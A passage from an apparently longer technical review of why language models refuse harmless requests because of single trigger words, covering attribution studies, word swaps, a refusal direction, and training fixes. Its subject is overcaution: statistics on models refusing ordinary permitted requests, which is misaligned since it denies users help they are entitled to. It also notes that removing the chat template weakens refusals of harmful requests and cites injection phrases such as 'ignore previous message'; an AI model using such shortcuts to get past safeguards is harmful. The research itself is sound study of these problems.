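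A second experiment changed the input and counted refusals. Shi and colleagues took ordinary questions that all seven of their models answered, replaced words in them with placeholders such as "[unethical]", and told the model which word each placeholder stood for. Llama-2-7B refused every question from one of the two sets, and GPT-4 refused 10%. The questions kept their meaning, so the refusals came from the wording. But the placeholders look like an attempt to hide something, which might make a careful reader suspicious too.

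Their remedy, self-contrastive decoding, compares the model's next-token scores with and without a safety-stressing system prompt, y and y′, and uses

y − α (y − y′)

with α = 2.5. Suppose "Sorry" scores 4 with the safety prompt and 2 without it, while "Sure" scores 1 and 2. The adjusted scores are −1 for "Sorry" and 3.5 for "Sure", so the model answers. Across eight models, this cut the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 37.2% to 4.8%. Simply removing the safety prompt had already brought it down to about 21%. The method reduces refusals in general and doesn't need to know which word caused them. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, have since proposed an adaptive form of contrastive decoding for the same purpose.

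### Attributions checked against marked words

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested whether attribution methods find the words that people would expect to cause a refusal. They built a set of 580 prompts, 340 safe and 240 unsafe, and marked the "Focus" words in each that might cause a refusal. One safe prompt is "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" They then ran three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and checked how often the highlighted tokens matched the marked words. SHAP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76, and ablation (occluding one token at a time) 0.71.

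These numbers measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. If the model refused the Christmas lights question because of "tangled mess", a faithful method would score lower for identifying that phrase. Yuan and colleagues also don't specify which output's probability they attributed. They could have used any of the options above, and each could give a different ranking of the words.

They then used SHAP to find the trigger words in a request and tried three fixes that need no training. The first tells the model to ignore the words. The second has a language model rephrase the request without them. The third, attention steering, lowers the model's attention to the words and suppresses some output logits. The table shows the percentage of prompts answered, averaged over four Llama models.

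| Fix | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 50.3 |
| Ignore the word | 93.0 | 52.6 |
| Rephrase the request | 97.7 | 53.3 |
| Attention steering | 95.7 | 61.0 |

Every fix also made the models answer more unsafe prompts, and attention steering raised the answer rate by about twice as many percentage points on unsafe prompts as on safe ones. We would expect this from hiding a word that is sometimes good evidence of harm. Yuan and colleagues write that newer models keep a better balance, since the fixes raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on unsafe prompts by at most three points. But that model already answered 68.5% of the unsafe prompts before any fix, so the fixes had fewer refusals to remove.

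### Attributing a stand-in classifier

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, trained a separate classifier for each of 25 chat models to predict which prompts that model would refuse. They fine-tuned each classifier from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the chat model's reactions to 30,000 prompts. The classifier has a score for "refuse", so they could compute integrated gradients on it. They then divided each token's attribution by the token's frequency in English to keep common words from dominating.

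For every prompt that the imitation predicted the chat model would refuse, they took the three tokens with the highest adjusted attributions and had GPT-4o-mini write a new, harmless prompt around them. The resulting collection has 450,000 prompts. They report that models from the same family tend to share triggers. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and "ians", while Llama models had more varied triggers. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high across families.

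The token "ians" probably comes from group names such as "Christians" or "Asians", since one of the two sources of prompts, ToxiGen, consists of statements about social groups. If so, refusals share a long-standing problem of hate speech classifiers, which is that they react to the names of groups. The frequency adjustment may exaggerate this problem because it divides a word's attribution by its frequency in English. For example, a word with an attribution of 0.5 that makes up one in 10,000 words would get an adjusted score of 5,000, while a word with an attribution of only 0.01 that makes up one in a million would get 10,000. A fragment like "ians" rarely occurs as a word on its own, so even a small attribution could put it near the top of the ranking.

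The attributions also describe the imitations rather than the chat models. An imitation can make the same decisions as its chat model for different reasons, and all 25 imitations learned from the same pool of prompts, which could make their triggers look more alike than those of the chat models. Pu and colleagues measured refusal rates on the chat models themselves, so their benchmark doesn't depend on whether the attributions are faithful.

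### The effect of swapping one word

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from five families on rewriting hateful English posts in a harmless form. The posts that the models refused to rewrite were about as long and as grammatically complex as the rest, so neither length nor grammatical complexity explains the refusals.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed single words in prompts to measure their effect on refusals. They studied eight open chat models: Qwen3.5 in five sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion weights, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a language model counted the answers in which the chat model said it could not or would not comply.

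They started with harmless prompts that a model refused, taken from OR-Bench, a large collection of prompts that look toxic but aren't. In each prompt, they deleted the words one at a time to find the one whose deletion moved the model's internal state furthest from refusal, a form of occlusion that uses an internal score. They then replaced that word with a synonym that has no association with harm. The swap lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that hardly affected the internal state changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

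This applies the swap test for reliance to refusals, and it depends on the synonym leaving the request unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had two other language models check this. One accepted 61% of the swaps as the same request, and the other accepted 79%. Where both models accepted a swap, it lowered the refusal rate by 2 to 16 points. That range is the better estimate of how much these refusals depend on a single word, because some of the larger effect probably came from asking a milder question.

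Some prompts contained a suspicious phrase, such as "without getting caught", instead of a single word. Deleting the phrase lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, but it also changed the request, so the drop doesn't measure keyword refusal alone.

### Ranking 71,583 words

Testing every word by sampling answers would take far too long, so Zhang and colleagues looked for an internal number to replace the refusal rate. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pairing a word associated with harm with a neutral one, such as "bomb" with "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and read the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a token, at the last two tokens before the answer. Subtracting the neutral version from the harmful one removes whatever the two have in common:

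D = h(prompt + "bomb") − h(prompt + "garden")

The average of D over all prompts and pairs is a single direction. It made up 30% of the squared size of the differences, compared with 15% for everything specific to individual words. The average would be close to zero if each word moved the hidden state in a different direction. The words with the least typical shifts were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

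On prompts and words left out of the calculation, the shift pointed along this direction 95% of the time, and larger shifts tended to come with larger increases in refusal (rank correlation 0.65). Pushing the hidden state along the direction also raised and lowered refusal in all eight models, so the direction causally affects refusal.

Zhang and colleagues then appended 71,583 words, one at a time, to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refuses, and recorded how far each word moved the hidden state along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest, and words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", ranked lowest. The rankings from two separate halves of the prompts were almost the same (correlation 0.95).

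To test the ranking, they appended 40 words from different parts of it to new prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, the change in the refusal rate ranged from −16.5 points for the lowest-ranked words to +36.7 for the highest, and the ranking correlated with these changes at 0.92. For the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.96.

However, the ranking mixes oversensitivity to words with reasonable reactions to what they add to a request. When the model refused after one of the top words was appended, its answer treated the word as part of the request 98.6% of the time. A request for gardening tips that ends in "pedophilia" is no longer plainly harmless, and "poetic" works as an instruction to write poetically.

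The ranking is more informative when applied to words already in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues next replaced the highest-ranked word in each harmless prompt with a low-ranking synonym. The table shows the refusal rates before the swap and how far they fell, for about 250 prompts per model.

| Model | Refused before (%) | Fall, highest-ranked word (points) | Fall, inert word (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
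| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9 | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9 | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9 | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1 | 20.4 | 3.3 |

The judges were stricter with these swaps and accepted only 33% and 53% of them as the same request. On the swaps both accepted, refusal fell by 5 to 20 points. Most of the effect came from removing the word, not from the choice of synonym. A synonym picked at random from the harmless candidates lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points, and picking the lowest-ranked one lowered it by only 2 to 8 more. Most refusals remained after the swap. Qwen3.5-4B still refused about two thirds of these harmless prompts, so a single trigger word can't be the whole cause.

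### How much the ranking changes

The ranking depends on the prompts used to make it. Zhang and colleagues made a second ranking for Qwen3.5-4B using 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost always answers, and its correlation with the first was only 0.32. The table gives the percentiles of some typical alarming words in each ranking.

| Word | Ranking from refused prompts | Ranking from ordinary prompts |
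|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

On ordinary prompts, three quarters of all words move the model towards refusal more than "shoot" does. The second ranking was also worse at predicting refusals (0.55 against 0.92), partly because it placed harmless words such as "phytoplankton" high. The ordinary prompts were 90 to 170 words long, while the refused ones averaged 19, so length may explain some of the difference. Another plausible explanation is that an alarming word matters most when the rest of the request already looks suspicious.

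Rankings differ between models too. The correlation with the Qwen3.5-4B ranking was 0.76 for the larger Qwen3.5-9B but 0.36 for Phi-4-mini. Each model's top 1% contained about 716 words, but only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. These comparisons may understate the agreement, since the other seven rankings each used just eight prompts and are probably noisier. But *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) also had to adjust to each model. It scores tokens by how closely their internal representation matches that of refusals, and it sets a separate threshold for each of three Llama and Qwen models.

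### Where the shift towards refusal arises

In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues also traced which layers produce the shift. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the shift along the refusal direction can be divided exactly among the layers. Feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately, contributed 73%, nearly all of it in the second half of the network. Direct attention to the alarming word contributed 1%. The model's attention to the alarming word was no higher than its attention to the neutral counterpart (7.17 against 7.36, summed over all heads).

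This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model refuses because it attends too much to harmful words. But feed-forward layers can't move information between tokens, so something else must first have carried the word's meaning to the end of the prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 layers move information between tokens with a newer mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, and the other eight use ordinary attention. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on another model, so the split may be different in a network that uses attention throughout.

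A word's own hidden state is also a poor measure of how far the word shifts the model towards refusal. A linear model predicted a word's shift from its embedding with a correlation of 0.78, so the effect is largely a fixed property of the word. But the word's hidden state showed no sign of pointing along the refusal direction (correlations between −0.35 and 0.04). The network turns the word into a push towards refusal only at the end of the prompt.

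### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Because refusal depends so much on wording, a false refusal rate depends as much on the test prompts as on the model. Shi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts even without a safety prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that the same model answered 94% of their prompts, which extend XSTest. In 2026, Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of OR-Bench's 1,319 hardest harmless prompts.

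The larger models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B fully or partly refused only 3.9% and 5.4% of Yuan and colleagues' safe prompts. For Qwen2-VL, which also reads images, the text of *Beyond Over-Refusal* gives a refusal rate of 57.2%, but its table gives 27.4%. The lower figure is probably right, because the table's rates for individual prompt types average about 26%.

Developers test their own models on other prompts and report much lower rates. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5's rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

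Cybersecurity is the exception. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses harmless requests more often. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

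These figures cover all false refusals, and safeguards around the model do some of the blocking, so the figures don't show how many refusals a single word triggered. But they suggest that for the largest commercial models the problem is now concentrated in a few technical fields, where "exploit" and "payload" are everyday words.

### What this means for a penalty

The penalties on hate speech classifiers worked with lists of 25 or 50 words, but a list for refusals would have to be far longer. In the harmless prompts that Zhang and colleagues edited, the highest-ranked word typically ranked between the 92nd and 96th percentile of the model's own ranking. Covering the trigger in half of these prompts would therefore take roughly 2,900 to 5,700 words. The words at the top of the ranking are mostly sexual terms and slurs, which rarely occur in the harmless requests that people complain about.

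A list made for one model would also suit another less well, and with a correlation of 0.36 the fit might be poor. In seven of the eight models, the model's own ranking found the right word to replace about as well as deleting the words one by one. So a list can work if developers build it from the model they are training, using prompts it wrongly refuses. But training would change the model and make the list out of date. Bose and colleagues rebuilt theirs after every pass through the data, but a new scan of 71,583 words on 48 prompts takes about 3.4 million short runs. Measuring attributions directly on the words of each training prompt would avoid both problems.

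The choice of attribution method also matters. Mathew and colleagues trained their classifier to attend to words that people had marked. In Qwen3.5-4B, a penalty that pushed attention away from alarming words would have almost nothing to reduce, because those words get no extra attention. Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures a word's effect whichever layers carry it. The score could be the log odds that the reply opens with a refusal, or the shift along the refusal direction.

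## Using attributions to train refusals that do not hang on one word

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have added the attributions of trigger words to the loss of refusal training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closest in *DeShortcut-Align*. They used attributions to choose which harmless prompts to add to the training data. They also added a consistency penalty to the loss, but it covers formatting markers and does not cover words. They worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

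### Scoring the words in a harmful request

Liu and colleagues start with a harmful request and a refusal that the model itself wrote. They keep the chain of thought and the refusal fixed, mask one token of the request, and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes. If A is the set of tokens in the refusal, the token sensitivity score of token i is

score(i) = | (1/|A|) Σ_{t∈A} [log p(y_t | request with i masked) − log p(y_t | full request)] |

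This is occlusion with the log probability of a refusal text in place of a classifier's score. If the refusal's tokens have an average log probability of −0.2 given the full request and −1.1 with one word masked, that word's score is 0.9.

They compute the score for the bare request and for two versions wrapped in different formatting, then average the three results. In one example, the opening word "Imagine" scored far above all others in the bare request but not in the wrapped versions, so averaging removes some effects of a word's position.

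The score has weaknesses as a measure of what makes the model refuse. Because it uses an absolute value, a word that makes refusal less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. The score is also computed for one particular refusal text, and such texts often name the subject, as in a refusal to help with "creating fake reviews". Masking "reviews" would make that wording less likely even if the model still refused. The fixed chain of thought also often restates the request and concludes that the model should decline. Liu and colleagues fix it to separate the final decision from the reasoning, but a word may already have had most of its effect through that reasoning.

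### Harmless prompts built around the sensitive words

Liu and colleagues don't mask the high-scoring words during training because they say this would break the grammar and meaning of the request. That is not a strong objection to a penalty, because Kennedy and colleagues blanked out group names throughout training, and replacing a word with a synonym would keep the sentence grammatical. But masking "SQL injection" removes what the request is about, and a model can't learn much about intent from the rest.

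They instead take the highest-scoring tokens from each harmful request, up to 15 and never more than half of its tokens. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that contains all of them. One harmful request asked for insider trading tips in flowery language. Its top tokens included "unpublished", "knowledge", "prices", "Begin" and "priv" (from "privy"), and GPT-4o used them in a request about presenting unpublished research on market dynamics at an academic conference. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the helpful answers.

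For supervised training, they added 627 such requests to 1,000 harmful ones. For reinforcement learning on their smaller models, they added 220 to 400. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge (here GPT-4o) scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Refusing a harmless request scored zero.

The table shows the results of reinforcement learning. The false refusal figures are averages over three sets of 100 harmless prompts, and the last column gives averages over three collections of harmful prompts.

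| Model | Training | False refusals (%) | Harmful requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | None | 1.67 | 46.42 |
| | Ordinary | 74.33 | 99.91 |
| | DeShortcut-Align | 31.00 | 97.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | None | 3.00 | 60.94 |
| | Ordinary | 42.33 | 99.53 |
| | DeShortcut-Align | 20.33 | 95.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 12.33 | 70.75 |
| | Ordinary | 34.00 | 99.55 |
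| | DeShortcut-Align | 18.67 | 98.29 |

False refusals fell by about half on every model, while the share of harmful requests blocked fell by one to five points. But the ordinary training is a weak baseline because it apparently used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would have earned nearly the full reward. Adding any harmless prompts with helpful answers to that training should reduce false refusals.

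The remaining 31% may also overstate how often the 7B model declines to help, because the tests count an answer with an unwarranted safety warning as a false refusal. The reward may have encouraged some of these warnings, since the judge gave a helpful answer only half marks unless the model also recognized why the request looked sensitive.

Liu and colleagues also tested 150 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart that GPT-4o wrote with the same sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7B model blocked 98.67% of the harmful requests and refused 94.67% of the harmless ones. With DeShortcut-Align, it blocked 98.00% of the harmful requests and refused 32.67% of the harmless ones.

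They read the first result as direct evidence that the model refuses because of particular words. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested harmless requests on the same topics without the sensitive words, since the model may be refusing because of the topic. The test behind the second result favours the method, because GPT-4o wrote the test prompts with the same instructions as the training prompts. A model could learn to recognize their style, such as the academic settings GPT-4o often uses.

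### How much the attributions add

In the more useful experiment for judging attributions, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on supervised examples and changed only the method of picking tokens for GPT-4o. WildJailbreak, in the last column, is a collection of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

| Tokens chosen by | False refusals (%) | Harmful requests blocked (%) | Blocked on WildJailbreak (%) |
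|---|---|---|---|
| No harmless prompts added | 48.67 | 90.20 | 84.80 |
| Chance | 35.33 | 80.22 | 62.80 |
| Input × gradient | 34.33 | 80.13 | 61.60 |
| Attention rollout | 32.67 | 85.31 | 71.20 |
| Token sensitivity score | 28.00 | 85.86 | 76.00 |

Choosing tokens at random produced about two thirds of the reduction in false refusals, 13.3 of 20.7 points. Choosing them by sensitivity score added another 7.3 points, about two standard errors with 300 test prompts. Random variation between training runs is probably not the main source of uncertainty, since three runs on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B differed by only about one point.

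Random choice is a strong baseline because the method picks half the tokens in a request of up to 30, so a random draw includes any given trigger word half the time. The comparison therefore shows that harmless prompts written in the vocabulary of harmful ones help a good deal, even when nobody has worked out which words set off the refusal. It doesn't show that trigger words are unimportant.

The attributions did more for safety. Every version with added prompts blocked fewer harmful requests than the one without, but the drop averaged 4.3 points with selection by sensitivity score and 10 points with random selection. On WildJailbreak, the gap between the two methods is 13 points, or about three standard errors.

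STAR-1, an earlier safety dataset of about 1,000 examples that uses no attributions, gave similar results. The same 7B model had 35.00% false refusals and blocked 90.67% of harmful requests after training on STAR-1, compared with 33.67% and 86.11% after training with the full supervised version of DeShortcut-Align. Liu and colleagues report no sensitivity scores for their finished models, so it is unknown whether the models' refusals depend less on the targeted words.

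### A penalty for formatting markers

The consistency penalty deals with a different shortcut. Developers wrap each message in a chat template, fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Liu and colleagues found that safety-trained models often stop refusing harmful requests when someone removes this template. After ordinary supervised training, the 7B model's block rate for harmful requests was 12.83 points lower without the template.

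Their remedy runs each harmful request through the model twice. The first run is normal, and in the second they stop the model from attending to the template. The loss is

total loss = task loss(y | X) + α × task loss(y | X′)

where y is the refusal, X is the normal input, X′ is the input with the template hidden, and α is 0.5. Kennedy and colleagues penalized the difference between two scores, whereas this loss trains the model to give the right response both times. It is closer to the approach of Heo and colleagues, who altered the forbidden inputs and still required the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the second term applies only to responses that received full marks from the judge.

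With the complete method, the supervised 7B model lost only 3.57 points when the template was hidden. The penalty did not consistently reduce false refusals. Without the harmless prompts, it lowered false refusals from 48.67% to 48.00% in supervised training and from 74.33% to 70.00% in reinforcement learning. With the harmless prompts, it raised them from 28.00% to 33.67% and from 28.67% to 31.00%, respectively. So the harmless prompts account for the fall in false refusals.

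Liu and colleagues restricted the penalty to the template because the template is unrelated to what the user wants, so hiding it never changes the right response. The word "kill" is different because it sometimes indicates what the user wants.

### Triggers that no keyword list would contain

Like the template, some phrases in a request have no bearing on whether it is harmful. In a request to fake a customer testimonial, for instance, "create a video" is harmless. Safety training can still teach a model to refuse in response to such phrases, as Xue and colleagues showed with their cleaned-up versions of harmful requests.

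They also tested how closely a harmless request has to resemble the training data before the model refuses it. GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up requests at three levels, with the same content in other words, with one detail missing, and with several missing. With refusals carrying a fifth of the weight in the loss, Llama 3 refused 71%, 64% and 45%, respectively. The first figure matches the refusal rate for the original cleaned-up requests, so wording made little difference when the content stayed the same. This is a problem for any penalty on single words, because replacing one word leaves the rest of the familiar content in place.

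Xue and colleagues reduced refusals by training the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. They compared training on 248 of these with training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a standard collection of general instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Llama 3 refused, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With cleaned-up requests |
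|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless prompts that look toxic (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

A small set of closely matched prompts worked much better than a large general one. Xue and colleagues explain the gains on database queries by pointing to words such as "drop" and "inject", which sound dangerous in other contexts. But the model trained with Alpaca also refused 96% of school maths problems, which rarely contain alarming words. It seems to have refused almost everything, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from the model answering by default again. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but all five refusal rates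 for Llama 3 in their table are above that level.

Matching the content closely mattered. Training on the rewritten requests with one detail missing raised refusals of ordinary chat questions from 21% to 55%, and training with several details missing raised them to 60%. The model also complied with fewer harmful requests, 3.5% and 4.2% respectively, compared with 8.0%. The refusal counts come from searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they miss polite refusals worded differently.

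A penalty can target phrases like "Can you help me" more easily than "kill", because replacing "Can you help me" with "Show me how to" doesn't change whether a request is harmful. A developer could therefore penalize any change in refusal after such a swap, on every prompt. These phrases are hard to find, because a list of alarming words would not contain them. GPT-4o could propose them, as it did for Xue and colleagues, but when it removes the harmful content from a request, it can leave some behind or remove harmless content too.

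### Changing the refusal that the word predicts

A keyword refusal links a word in the request to an opening in the reply, so developers can also weaken the link by changing the replies used in training. In their keyword experiment, Kim and Kim found that a word triggered more refusals when a stock refusal had followed it in training. They also varied the refusals for all harmful requests and measured how many of XSTest's safe prompts Llama-3.1-8B then answered.

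| Training responses to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39 |
| Reason first, stock refusal at the end | 60 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44 |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 55 |
| Reason only | 71 |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80 |

The polite opening did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it is not a refusal. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening, whatever it means, encourages the model to link it with surface features of the request. A single opening is easy to predict from one word, whereas an explanation that names counterfeiting or burglary is harder to predict that way because the model has to identify what the request is about.

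The versions that gave only a reason complied with 2% to 6% of the harmful requests in two test sets, while the stock-refusal model complied with 2%. On four collections that include disguised harmful requests, the reason-only model complied with 20% on average and the stock-refusal model with 21%.

This remedy needs no list and no attributions, so a developer would probably try it before a penalty. It also makes a penalty harder to define, because refusals that explain the danger have no typical opening. A score built on the probability of "I can't" would be close to zero for them.

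Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, also placed the refusal later in the response, after a short reflection on the request. They fine-tuned 15 models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. When GPT-4 wrote the reflections, the share of safe prompts that Llama-2-70B answered rose from 64% to 96% on XSTest and from 46% to 68% on the harder OR-Bench prompts. The model complied with none of XSTest's harmful prompts before or after.

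They then used attributions to check whether the model had become less sensitive to words like "kill". They replaced the sensitive word in five prompts with a neutral one, such as "love", and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. The change was smaller in the model trained with reflections, so they conclude that it relies less on sensitive tokens.

The check is too small to support much, and the prompts don't suit its purpose. Si and colleagues describe them as safe XSTest prompts, but the charts are for requests such as "How to kill a person?" and "How to make cocaine?" The trigger word should have a large attribution in those requests, because a good model refuses to explain how to kill a person but answers a question about how to love one. A smaller attribution could mean that the model refuses the harmful request less firmly or refuses the harmless one more often.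 To show the improvement they describe, Si and colleagues would need the attribution to drop for "How do I kill a Python process?" and stay high for the harmful request.

### Filters have a score already

Safety filters don't need a refusal score, which is difficult to define. A filter is a classifier with a harmful and a harmless class, so a developer could add the SOC penalty to its loss without changing any formulas.

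Filters and defences against prompt injection show why someone might want to train refusals this way. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a chat model will read, such as a web page. Training examples of these attacks are full of phrases like "ignore previous message". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five filters, including one from Meta, and two methods that fine-tune the chat model itself to resist injections. They used 113 harmless prompts that contain strings common in attacks and, for comparison, nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts.

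Their design compares each prompt x with two altered copies. One contains a trigger such as "sudo" or "override", and the other contains a random technical term of about the same length. If the model goes by the trigger, only the first copy should raise the probability of rejection:

P(reject | x with trigger) > P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x with random term)

In the reported results, inserting one trigger raised false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting random terms did not. The copy with random terms is a useful control that most swap tests lack. Without it, a rise could be due to any inserted word making the sentence odd.

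The same study found a shortcut based on position, which a penalty on words could not remove. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 fine-tuned with StruQ, one of the two injection defences, refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before the defence training, it had refused the second 4% of the time. Attacks usually come late in a prompt, so the model apparently learned to treat whatever comes last as a likely attack. An attribution for "sudo" does not measure this effect, and pushing that attribution to zero might make the model depend more on position.

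Penalizing trigger words in a filter raises the same problem as it does with "kill". Replacing "Ignore" with "Summarize" in "Ignore the previous instructions" turns an attack into a harmless request, so the word is part of the evidence, even though it is poor evidence in a question about ignoring a compiler warning. SOC would probably work better than plain occlusion because it leaves some room for the combination of "ignore" and "previous instructions" to count. Nobody appears to have tested it on this kind of filter.

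### A direct penalty on refusals

The following penalty is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let R(x) be the probability that the model refuses request x, measured for example by how its reply is likely to open. Let x′ be the same request with the trigger word replaced by a neutral one. The penalty is

α [log R(x) − log R(x′)]²

| Request | Replacement for "kill" | Refusal before | Refusal after | Penalty with α = 1 |
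|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | stop | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| How do I kill my neighbour? | greet | 0.98 | 0.02 | 15.1 |

In the first row, log 0.60 − log 0.05 is 2.48, and its square is 6.2. In the second row, the difference is 3.89, and its square is 15.1. The penalty is more than twice as large for the correct refusal as for the mistaken one. With log odds in place of log probabilities, the penalties would be 11.2 and 60.6, an even larger imbalance. A better model makes the imbalance larger, because it is more likely to refuse the harmful request and to answer the harmless copy.

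The same objection does not apply to group names in a hate speech detector, at least when the replacement is another group.

| Text | Replacement | Correct decision before | Correct decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbour baked us bread | Christian | Harmless | Harmless |
| Muslims are vermin | Christians | Hateful | Hateful |
| How do I kill a Python process? | stop | Answer | Answer |
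| How do I kill my neighbour? | greet | Refuse | Answer |

For group names, the correct decision is the same in both rows, so a classifier can have zero penalty and make no errors. Exceptions, such as the insult "That's so gay", are a minority. For "kill", the last row makes this impossible, because a model with zero penalty would treat killing a neighbour and greeting one alike. Hateful posts usually express contempt through words other than the group name, such as "vermin", but in the last request only "kill" makes the request harmful.

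How much damage this does depends on α. Suppose training holds R(x′) for the harmful request fixed at 0.02 and uses the usual task loss, −log R(x), to encourage refusal. The total loss is then

−log R + α (log R − log 0.02)²

Its derivative with respect to log R is −1 + 2α (log R − log 0.02), which is zero when log R = log 0.02 + 1/(2α). When α is below about 0.13, this point lies above R = 1, so the task loss outweighs the penalty and the model keeps refusing. The refusal probability settles at 24% with α = 0.2 and at 3% with α = 1. A developer who raised α gradually would see no effect on this request until about 0.13, then lose the refusal within a small range.

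If training does not hold R(x′) fixed, the model can also lower the penalty by refusing the harmless copy, which is easier than learning to answer the original request. When a refusal is nearly certain, its log probability hardly changes with the underlying score, so the penalty has little effect on the original request. In the neighbour example, it pushes the copy's score up 49 times as hard as it pushes the original's score down (0.98/0.02), and the model would learn to refuse "How do I greet my neighbour?" For the Python example, the ratio is 2.4. Any version of this penalty should therefore hold R(x′) fixed, so that training can only change the response to the original request.

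### Penalizing only harmless prompts

A developer could apply the penalty only to prompts known to be harmless, which would remove the conflict in the neighbour example from the loss.

The restriction gives up much of the method's appeal, which was that it needs no new data. Developers would need harmless prompts containing each trigger word, and someone would have to check that the prompts are harmless. This is feasible. When Liu and colleagues had an expert inspect a sample of GPT-4o's harmless requests, 98.67% passed. But developers who have such prompts can also write helpful answers to them and train on those directly, as both Liu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues did.

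The penalty would then be weaker than the ordinary loss at first. In the Python example, the ordinary loss for a harmless prompt, −log(1 − R), pushes the refusal score down with a strength of 0.60. With α = 0.1 and the copy held at 0.05, the penalty adds 0.20 in the same direction. When the refusal probability has fallen to 0.20, the two are about equal, at 0.20 and 0.22. The penalty could therefore help remove the last persistent refusals. It also needs no written answer, which would save effort on a large collection of prompts, but it only discourages the refusal and doesn't teach the model what to answer instead.

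The swaps are also a problem because replacing a single word often changes the request, as experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed. When a replacement makes the request milder, the penalty trains the model to treat the original like the milder version, which is not always right even for harmless prompts.

A more basic limit is that the penalty only compares a request with its copy, and the model may refuse both. Qwen3.5-4B refused about 93% of a set of harmless prompts, and still refused about 65% after Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked word. A prompt with these rates would have a penalty of (log 0.93 − log 0.65)², or 0.13, compared with 6.2 for the Python example. Even if training removed the penalty completely, the model would still refuse this prompt 65% of the time, whereas training on a helpful answer could lower the rate further. The penalty is also weakest on the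 model with the most false refusals.

Restricting the penalty to harmless prompts also doesn't guarantee that harmful ones stay unaffected. Even when Garg and colleagues applied their pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments, it made the classifier treat groups more alike in toxic ones. That effect was welcome for group names, but with "kill" it would make the model less sensitive to the word in "How do I kill my neighbour?" The harmful prompts most at risk are short ones in which a single word makes the request harmful, and an average over a benchmark full of long, detailed requests could hide a drop in refusals on them.

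## Penalizing or editing the model's internal representation of refusal

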